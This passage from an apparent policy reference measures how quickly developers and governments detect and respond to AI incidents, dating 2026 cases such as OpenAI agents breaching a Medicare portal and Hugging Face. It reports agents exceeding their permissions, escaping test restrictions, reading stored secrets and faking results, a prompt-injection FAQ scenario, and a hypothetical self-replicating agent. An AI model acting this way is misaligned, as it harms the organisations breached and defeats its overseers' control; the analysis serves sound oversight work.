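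5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The answers lead to one of three results: "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. The researchers worked through ten cases and asked which criterion would have triggered escalation in each, and what evidence available at the time would have supported it. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

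Five cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, but less well for harm that builds up from many small events. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour at the peak. Each image alone might rate only level 2 or 3, and the case escalated only because the fourth criterion combined them.

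That result is less reliable than it looks. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfake case, and another about psychological harm from chatbots, reached only level 3 in every category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. Escalation for severity requires level 4. They argue, reasonably, that the combined harm was clearly worse than level 3, but an official who followed the written scale would apparently not have escalated either case.

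One of the discarded cases is particularly relevant to measuring decision time. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged a user's violent conversations, the company did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the framework's first criterion because AI had not caused the attack. A log limited to incidents caused by AI would therefore omit it, even though a warning reached an organisation and apparently went no further, which is what a warning-to-decision interval should capture.

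Gomez and colleagues trace the problems to four features of existing rules, and borrow remedies from other fields:

| Weakness | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody must confirm harm first | Under SB 53, theft of model weights counts only if death, injury or property damage follows | A list of events that countries must always report, as WHO has for smallpox |
| Assessors judge each incident alone | Thousands of separate deepfakes | Combining incidents with the same root cause, as DORA requires |
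| Nobody can test the threshold | "Serious harm to a person's health" in the AI Act | Measurable limits, such as DORA's 100,000 affected clients |
| The harm has no start or end | About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Reporting an abnormal rise above a baseline, as banks do with fraud losses |

The first weakness is serious because a developer may see a model help someone with a weapon but have no way of knowing what that person did next. One SB 53 trigger avoids this problem. It covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The Code may have another, since its five-day category includes theft of model weights and does not mention injury. But the Code gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident generally requires harm. A company could therefore argue that it need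 not report a theft with no known victims.

When harm is continuous, the trigger for reporting should be a rise above a baseline, much as the 7-1-7 clock for endemic diseases starts when a threshold is crossed. If any harm at all were the trigger, the alarm would be constant. But a baseline requires companies to count the same thing, and OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" currently describe overlapping problems in different ways. Private companies also hold most of the data and have the least incentive to report it.

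The study gives good reasons to expect under-detection but doesn't measure it. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to the ten cases, but they didn't apply SB 53 or the AI Act to each case and count how many those laws would miss. Their criticisms of the laws come from reading the texts. They also designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. Having independent assessors work from the same files would show how much the judgments vary. The sepsis reviewers often disagreed despite having a written rule, so full agreement seems unlikely for AI incidents.

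The criteria also contain no measure of time. The researchers considered including how long an incident went undetected, but left it out because they saw it as a property of the monitoring rather than of the incident. That makes sense for deciding whether to escalate, but it means an official could take a month to apply the eight criteria and still have applied them all correctly.

### Notice within 24 hours

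Developers can shorten the qualifying step by doing most of its work before an incident occurs. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that US developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier system. This is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Under this proposal, any event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

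Suppose a developer has claimed that its system cannot meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure. It then finds the system giving a user step-by-step instructions for intercepting communications at an electricity substation. The claim now looks false, so the developer must report the event, even if the power supply has not been disrupted. If the rule instead covered events that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, as in the OECD's definition of an AI hazard, staff might first have to find an expert on power grids to assess the risk.

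Ortega bases the deadline on rules in other dangerous industries. US laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. Nuclear plants have between 1 and 24 hours, depending on severity, and airlines must report accidents immediately. These industries also report events that harmed nobody. In 2024 a nuclear plant reported that its secondary containment had stopped working for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

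The precedents support a short deadline better than they support this definition of an incident. The nuclear regulator publishes a list of reportable events, such as the activation of an emergency cooling system, that plant operators cannot shorten. An AI developer would write its own claims, so it could reduce the number of incidents it had to report by making fewer claims.

Ortega recognises this incentive and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims are harder to evade, but staff would again have to judge whether a particular event bears on "unacceptable cyber risk", perhaps at night and without an expert.

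The proposal also does not specify how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened. If a developer has claimed that its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them, every successful bypass arguably weakens that claim, and a popular system might have many in a day. The agency could then face a flood of minor reports, as data protection authorities do. A low standard for reporting may still be right for the most dangerous capabilities if the agency has enough staff to sort the reports.

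A third objection is that a developer may understand very little after 24 hours. Ortega accepts this and asks only for a short account of what happened, its effects and what the developer has done so far. The developer could report this through an emergency phone line or an inbox monitored at all hours. That seems a fair compromise, since the agency mainly needs to know early that it may have to act.

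The agency would have the power to coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require developers to improve their safeguards, but it would have no deadline for any of these. In Ortega's hypothetical example, a developer reports an attack on the electricity grid's staff after 6 hours, and the agency begins investigating the cause 20 days after the report. Ortega doesn't say when the agency first acts. He does cite government response times in past emergencies. US authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, and the partial evacuation around Three Mile Island came about 56 hours after the accident. Examples like these could be a starting point for the agency's target, although they come from only a few famous disasters.

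### Japan's framework for organisations

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, advises organisations that use AI. It adapts the US standards agency NIST's incident response cycle, which security teams already follow. It is a conceptual framework and sets no reporting deadline.

It defines an AI incident as unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than an organisation or society will tolerate. Under this definition, staff may not recognise an AI incident at first. In many cases, they detect an ordinary security problem and only later trace it to an AI system. A clock that starts at awareness of the model's involvement, like the Code's, does not count the time between detecting the problem and tracing it to the model.

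The summary edition from the Japan AI Safety Institute has a section on "evaluation metrics for response level". There are two metrics. Observability is how well staff can see what the system is doing and why, which they need for detection and analysis. Controllability is how well they can stop or change its behaviour, which they need for containment and recovery. Together they give four possible states:

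| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can observe it | Ideal | Limited control: they can see the problem but not contain it |
| Staff cannot observe it | Limited observation: they may have to shut down far more than necessary | Unmanaged: the most dangerous state |

Both metrics describe capacity rather than elapsed time, like the scores in the Joint External Evaluation. An organisation in the "ideal" box could still take a whole weekend to notice a fault. The grid is more useful for explaining a delay once someone has measured it.

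One of the Institute's scenarios shows how to add the times. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's FAQ, and its call-centre AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. Return requests overwhelm the warehouse, and nobody can find the cause. The company could test observability by planting a harmless false entry in a copy of the system and timing how long staff take to find it. It could test controllability by timing how long they then take to switch to a clean FAQ without shutting down the whole service. If staff found the entry in five minutes but needed three hours to get permission to switch, better monitoring software would not help much.

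The Institute also proposes an early warning network for organisations to share AI vulnerabilities, signs of abnormal behaviour and countermeasures. It wants members to agree in advance on confidentiality and on how to correct false alarms. They would also need to agree on how soon a member must pass on a warning and how soon the others must reply.

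## Timelines of AI incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, often for hours.) Enough dates are public to give detailed timelines for two of these incidents and partial ones for a few others.

The milestones need some adjustment. Emergence is the first unauthorised access to an outside system. Detection is when a person first notices the access, even if the evidence was already in a developer's logs. Notification has two dates, since a developer may tell the affected organisation and its government on different days. The last two milestones are the decision to contain the incident and the first action that contains it.

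### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, learned of this from OpenAI nearly three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates most of the events below using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

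| Event | Date and time | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 19 June, 04:00–05:00 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | By 12 August | 54 or fewer |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 02:42 | 83 |
| Staff find the email | 11 September, 14:12 | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness, and executives agree to close the portal | 15 September | 88 |
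| Agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September, 17:26 | 88 |
| Portal goes offline | 15 September, 18:00 | 88 |
| Minister's advisers learn of the incident | 17 September | 90 |
| Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said 84 days passed between the access and the email, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count uses the US date for the access and the Australian date for the email. In San Francisco, where OpenAI's security team is based, the agent gained access on 18 June and OpenAI sent the email on 9 September. The gap is 83 days in either time zone. One day makes little difference here, but the same error could change whether an organisation is judged to have met a one-day limit.

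The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says OpenAI discovered the incident in August but gives no exact date, which would mean that notification took between 10 and 40 days. The released documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so notification took at least 29 days, and no more than 40 if the company first learned of the access in August. Even 29 days is longer than any of the AI-specific legal deadlines, though it is unclear whether any of them applied. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

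On the same assumption, detection took 43 to 54 days and was the longest interval. It could easily have taken longer, because OpenAI found the access after the Hugging Face breach in July led it to review old test and training runs.

OpenAI says it was slow to notify Services Australia because it wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The email it eventually sent had only five paragraphs, and a two-line version in August would have been enough for the agency to start looking for the weakness. None of these accounts gives a date for a decision by OpenAI to notify the agency or to wait, so we can't tell how much of the 29 days it spent investigating and how much it spent deliberating.

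### Five days inside the Australian government

OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for security tip-offs, which attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day. The email went unread for 35½ hours, although the agency has a 24-hour security centre. Staff found it on a Friday afternoon and began to validate the weakness on Monday. On Tuesday executives agreed to take the portal offline as a precaution.

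The documents give the day of that decision but not the time. It came before 18:00, so the interval from warning to decision was at most 5 days and 15 hours. The email went unread for about a quarter of that interval, and checking took up the rest, which included a weekend. A phone call to the security centre would probably have saved more time than a faster executive meeting.

Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, on the day staff confirmed the weakness. If telling the Directorate counts as notifying government, notification took 34 days from 12 August instead of 29. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it after nine days, on the same day that one of the minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute.

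The low rating was defensible for an ordinary cyber incident, because OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. But the incident was nationally important because an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone intending it to, and the rating didn't reflect that. An agency that escalates incidents based only on the damage they cause will tend to escalate such cases slowly.

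The delay may have done little harm, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access. But the weakness stayed open for 88 days after the agent first used it, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian had earlier reported that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The documents, however, record several discussions between the agency and OpenAI on 19 September.

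### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the end of the intrusion to 13 July.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected it "earlier this week". Drawing on the company's later technical timeline, Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Detection therefore took about two days, containment followed almost immediately, and the company disclosed the incident publicly three days later.

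OpenAI took longer to discover its part in the incident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the date as 16 July.) On 19 July OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about activity in its own network. On 20 July it found stolen Hugging Face credentials, asked Hugging Face to replace them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after the breach. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

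OpenAI's first alert in this investigation came 8 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI made the connection to the intrusion after 9 days and told Hugging Face the same day. Under the 7-1-7 definition, which counts a record by any source, detection took about two days, but this credits OpenAI with Hugging Face's detection. As with dwell time, it makes sense to report separate detection dates for the developer and the victim.

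### Four warnings before and during the breach

An 8-day detection interval also leaves out what some OpenAI staff already knew. The technical report describes four occasions when staff or monitoring tools noticed agents doing things they should not have been able to do. Times are in UTC.

| Warning | What OpenAI did | Time from warning to action |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | No decision in OpenAI's account | Unknown |
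| 27 June: a security alert | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | No action |
| 5 July: an alert after a server failed | Takes the server offline; resumes testing on 7 July | Same day |
| 19 July, 12:03: a security alert | Begins stopping the tests at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The advice of 27 June is the clearest example in these incidents of a recorded choice not to act. It apparently came quickly, so an organisation that measured only the time from warning to decision would have scored well, even though the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems 14 days later. OpenAI's account doesn't say who accepted the advice, why, or when anyone would review the decision, so it is hard to judge whether it was reasonable at the time. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It would help to know how many similar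 alerts had led to nothing.

The late-May observation did not reach the decision-makers before testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. About 40 days before that alert, one team had seen agents exchanging messages, and the on-call staff had since connected the 27 June alert with the same behaviour. The delay was in forwarding this information, so faster deliberation on 5 July would not have shortened it.

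The response on 19 July was much quicker, but the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets at 14:43, 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert and almost three hours before responders began stopping the tests. A response time that would be excellent for a disease outbreak can be too slow for an AI agent. The three dated alerts all came at a weekend, the last at 05:03 on a Sunday in San Francisco. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether this delayed the response.

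OpenAI is now writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test or training run. The outline in its technical report gives no time limit for that decision.

### When the training pause began

OpenAI contained the incident in stages. It had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Staff had shut down the rest of that model's family by 23 July, except for one version that they found later and shut down on 29 July.

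The wider pause is harder to date. OpenAI's August summary lists delays to its frontier training runs among its responses to the breach but gives no dates. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI therefore decided to pause no later than 18 August, 29 days after it connected its agents with the breach, and possibly weeks earlier. These dates don't show whether its leaders decided within days and took time to carry out the pause, or debated for weeks.

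### Other incidents, with fewer dates

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during faulty security tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It had halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July, a week before the disclosure. The halt came 84 to 113 days after the first incident, depending on the day in April. Without a detection date, that period can't be divided into time to detect and time to respond.

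**Google's** incident happened in May, and the company confirmed it around 19 September, about 16 to 20 weeks later. The dates of detection, notification and containment are unknown.

In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and, by 25 September, had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. If the 20 September incident prompted the wider pause, the decision took 5 days at most. But the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. If those incidents prompted it, the decision took longer, and how much longer depends on when OpenAI learned of them. The warning-to-decision interval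 can't be calculated without a record of which warning led to the decision.

OpenAI was also slow to disclose an incident from the spring. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) describes it as a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. MLex published OpenAI's statement about it on 5 September, roughly three to six months after the incident. In early August, Willison (2026) noted an OpenAI post about two more cases, which involved tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Irregular, a security company. In the Irregular case, a model attacked a real website during a test that should have been offline.

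Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, but gives no dates for the attacks.

### All the dates together

In this table a question mark means that the date is unknown from the accounts cited here. "By" marks the latest possible date.

| Incident | Emergence | Detection | Affected party told | Government told | Decision to contain | First containing action | Public told |
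|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (OpenAI) | 10 September | 10 September | 15 September | 15 September | About 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | About 13 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | ? | ? | 13 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's tests | April onwards | ? | ? | ? | ? | 23 July | 30 July |
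| Google | May | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | About 19 September |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | ? | ? | ? | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| German website (OpenAI) | Spring | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | By 5 September |
| Outside tests of OpenAI's models | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | By 5 August |
| Meta's tests | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | By 26 August |

Only the Medicare incident has a date in every column, partly because a senator asked for the documents. Hugging Face reported its breach to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, but the date is unknown. For the other six incidents, 29 of the 42 entries are blank. Companies have mostly published when an incident happened and when they announced it, the two dates least useful for finding the cause of a delay.

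In both of the well-dated incidents, the longest interval between milestones was the time the developer took to detect the incident. This took up roughly half to three-fifths of the 88 days in the Medicare case, and 8 of the 9 days before OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. This suggests looking first at how developers monitor their tests. However, the developer's monitoring and the affected organisation's monitoring did not work together in either case. Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, and Hugging Face found its breach before OpenAI knew about it.

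### A selected sample

The table includes only incidents that companies found and chose to disclose, or that somebody else made public. Many others exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A median from the table would therefore be a poor guide to AI incidents in general, particularly undetected ones.

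The cluster of disclosures between July and September is also weak evidence of whether incidents became more common. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. If the review finds an incident from that month, the detection interval could be about 11 months. Analysts should therefore report incidents found in such reviews separately from those found by live monitoring.

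Most of the dates come from the companies whose response times are being measured. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, provide the main outside check on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They investigated the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI set 7–13 July as the period of the incident. The late-May warning and the response from 19 July onwards fall outside both periods, so the dates that matter most for judging OpenAI's decisions come largely from its own report.

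The Medicare case shows the value of records held outside the company. Services Australia's emails have timestamps that OpenAI does not control, and they establish the time of notification to the minute. The date on which OpenAI became aware of the access is less well supported, because it relies on an internal document and is only the latest day on which staff could have learned of it.

OpenAI has since set targets for disclosing incidents. An email among the released documents, citing news reports, lists 6 business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Tom's Hardware reports that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". The Medicare breach would have belonged on that track, so it would have had no deadline in days. If the 6- and 12-day limits had applied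 from 12 August, they would have expired on 20 and 28 August, well before the email to Services Australia.

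## Designing a timeliness benchmark for an AI crisis mechanism

OpenAI's disclosure targets limit how long the company should take to announce an incident, but not how long the recipient can take to respond. Services Australia, for example, left the Medicare email unread for a day and a half. An AI crisis mechanism is a standing arrangement for getting such warnings to people with authority to act on them. Governments have announced several arrangements that could become crisis mechanisms, but almost none has a time limit.

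### What exists so far

The most prominent is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit. Each government described it in one sentence. The White House sentence, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". China's sentence appears in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Neither sentence includes a time for acknowledging a warning, convening officials or deciding. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House gave no start date, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

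The channel was still unfinished in November. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim of the talks was to set it up, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Negotiators were due to discuss the details on 19 November (Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026)), but it is unclear whether they settled them. Bessent later reported that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. If the two sides agreed a response time in the same way, outsiders could not check whether they kept to it.

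Getting even this far took about three years. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a first attempt in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

The hardest remaining question is probably what should trigger a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests sending one when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the Medicare one between the US and China would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo also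 points out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to it, and probably technical staff dedicated to the channel.

Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which is mainly about oversight inside companies. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures is a deadline for responding to a warning.

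The EU AI Office has no deadline for responding to a company's report. National market surveillance authorities have seven days to take measures, but no separate deadline for acknowledging a report or convening.

National AI institutes mostly test models and do research. A chapter on crisis preparedness by Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends giving these institutes formal roles in crisis response, which suggests that many have none. It is unclear whether any AI institute has committed to responding to a warning within a set time. In the Medicare case, Australia's institute heard of the breach nine days after the government did, so a time limit on its own response would have made little difference.

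### What the proposals ask for

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examine cases where people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and exercise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting, set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so a late decision to respond to this hazard may achieve nothing.

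Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, build on a system that already exists. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply them to generative AI. The researchers suggest measures for each phase:

1. Prevention and preparedness: developers fix in advance which safeguards they will add when a model reaches a dangerous capability.
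2. Monitoring and early warning: developers and regulators test models regularly and watch for suspicious use.
3. Response and rescue: developers restrict access to the dangerous model and report to the authorities.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents.

Zhang and colleagues concentrate on prevention and monitoring. They want China to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards that follow. Such a policy can shorten a committee's deliberation considerably because it settles decisions in advance. But someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the four phases contain no separate step for that judgement. It falls between early warning and response, so a delay there could easily go unrecorded.

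In the paper's own example, Chinese regulators "moved swiftly" in early 2026 to restrict OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The paper gives no dates for the first warning or the restriction, so readers can't tell whether "swiftly" meant two days or two months.

Chatham House argues that the harm in past crises often depended on how fast governments responded. It wants governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions, such as powers to demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system. Courts and transparency rules would prevent misuse. It also recommends drafting international agreements before anyone needs them. For example, the text of an agreement to phase down a group of climate-warming gases was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. It considers large multilateral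 meetings too slow for the emergency itself, so it says officials need back-channels and cross-border teams of experts.

These proposals are sensible and would probably help a government respond faster. But their main recommendations are to act quickly, with no target in hours or days, so it would be hard to tell afterwards whether a mechanism had worked as intended.

### A scorecard for one warning

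The scorecard below and its time limits are original to this reference. The scorecard covers the milestones of receipt, convening, decision and start of action, and adds an acknowledgement and a message to those affected.

| Milestone | What counts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Warning logged | The warning arrives at the mechanism's contact point | Automatic timestamp |
| Acknowledged | A person replies to the sender and names the officer in charge | The reply |
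| Members convened | Enough members to make a decision have joined | Call log |
| Decision recorded | The body chooses to act, to wait or to dismiss the warning, and gives a reason | Log entry with time and name |
| Action begun | Someone starts the first step that the decision ordered | Dispatch order or system log |
| Affected parties told | The organisations or governments at risk receive a first message | Sent message or call record |

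An automatic reply doesn't count as an acknowledgement, since even the unread inbox at Services Australia could have sent one within a second.

Every interval starts when the warning is logged, so early delays also show up in the later results. The last milestone, telling those affected, can come at any point. It's usually best to do this before the decision, because those affected may be able to act without it. For example, a company whose passwords have leaked can replace them without waiting for a committee to agree.

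The benchmark has to count a reasoned decision to wait as a decision. Suppose two committees each receive 20 warnings in a year, of which 18 are false alarms, and the metric counts only protective action taken within a day. One committee restricts a system after every warning and scores 100%. The other checks each warning the same day, acts on the two real ones and dismisses the rest, and it scores 10%. The metric would therefore reward restricting systems in response to false alarms. If any reasoned decision counts, both committees score 100% on speed, and a separate record of decision quality shows which was better.

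A decision to wait counts only until its review date, so that the body cannot end the measured interval just by postponing. If that date passes without a new entry, the warning returns to undecided, and the interval is measured from the original logging time until somebody decides. The body should also publish how often it has postponed each decision.

### Clocks for hours, days and months

A single set of time limits would be far too slow for an AI agent breaking into computers and unnecessarily fast for a capability growing over a year.

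| Limit, counted from logging | Incident unfolding in hours | Harm spreading over days | Capability rising over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Members convened | 45 minutes | 24 hours | 14 days |
| Decision recorded | 90 minutes | 48 hours | 30 days |
| Action begun | 2 hours | 72 hours | 45 days |
| Affected parties told | 2 hours | 48 hours | 30 days |
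| Longest wait before a review (from the decision) | 6 hours | 3 days | 60 days |

A two-hour limit on action would have come just in time in the Hugging Face breach, where agents read hundreds of stored secrets 2 hours 40 minutes after OpenAI's last alert. It would still be too slow against many criminal intruders, who take 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine. The duty officer therefore needs standing permission to take reversible steps, such as suspending an account, which the committee can then extend or undo. The automatic powers that Chatham House proposes would be most useful for incidents that unfold within hours.

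**Days.** Services Australia received OpenAI's email early on a Thursday and agreed to close the portal the following Tuesday. A 48-hour limit would have expired early on Saturday, so staff would have had to check the weakness at once to meet it. But at Grok's peak rate of 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, a 48-hour delay would allow about 320,000 more, so an incident at that rate probably belongs on the hours clock.

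A body that is running late would be tempted to choose a slower clock, much as ambulance services downgraded late calls. A warning should therefore start on the fastest clock that its contents could reasonably justify. If the duty officer moves it to a slower one, the log should record the reason and the results on both clocks.

**Months.** For a capability that grows steadily, the damage from delay is that the decision no longer fits the systems it covers. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% reliability. Rounding to 4 months, the usual growth formula gives the increase during a six-month decision:

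```
growth = 2^(delay / doubling time) = 2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8
```

Suppose a committee receives a warning about models that can complete 8-hour tasks and takes six months to decide. By then, the best models can complete tasks of about 23 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the committee might not be able to measure how much the models had improved.

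The doubling time is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons at 50% reliability have doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days may be a little too short.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
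| 89 days | × 4.1 | × 1.26 |
| 4 months | × 2.8 | × 1.19 |
| 196 days | × 1.9 | × 1.11 |

With a 30-day limit on decisions, the horizon grows by about a quarter or less on any of these estimates, whereas over a six-month decision it at least roughly doubles. Danger doesn't necessarily grow in proportion, however. A threefold rise in the horizon may change little, while a small one may be enough to let a model help an amateur build a weapon. A committee that needs longer than 30 days should therefore write its decision for the models it expects when the decision takes effect.

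The clock measured in months also needs a starting point, since rising capability has no clear start date. A threshold in a frontier safety policy can provide one, because the developer sets it beforehand and tests for it regularly. Test results are rarely clear near the threshold, so the policy should also cover doubtful ones. Zhang and colleagues describe how Anthropic activated stronger protections for a new model in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. A rule that required proof could delay such a decision for months.

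Companies can also drop voluntary thresholds. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 removed its commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. METR's policy director worried that moving away from yes-or-no thresholds could let risk build up gradually, with no single moment that prompts a response. Without a threshold, a timeliness metric has no time zero, so a regulator that wants to use the months clock should set its own threshold.

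### One warning, scored

In a hypothetical country, a national committee of six can order AI developers and cloud companies to suspend systems, and four members are enough to decide. One Saturday, the committee receives a warning of a kind for which response time is measured in hours.

- 02:10: a cloud company reports that an AI agent from a developer's test has used passwords stolen from three firms to start copies of itself on rented servers.
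- 02:19: the duty officer phones the company and takes charge of the case.
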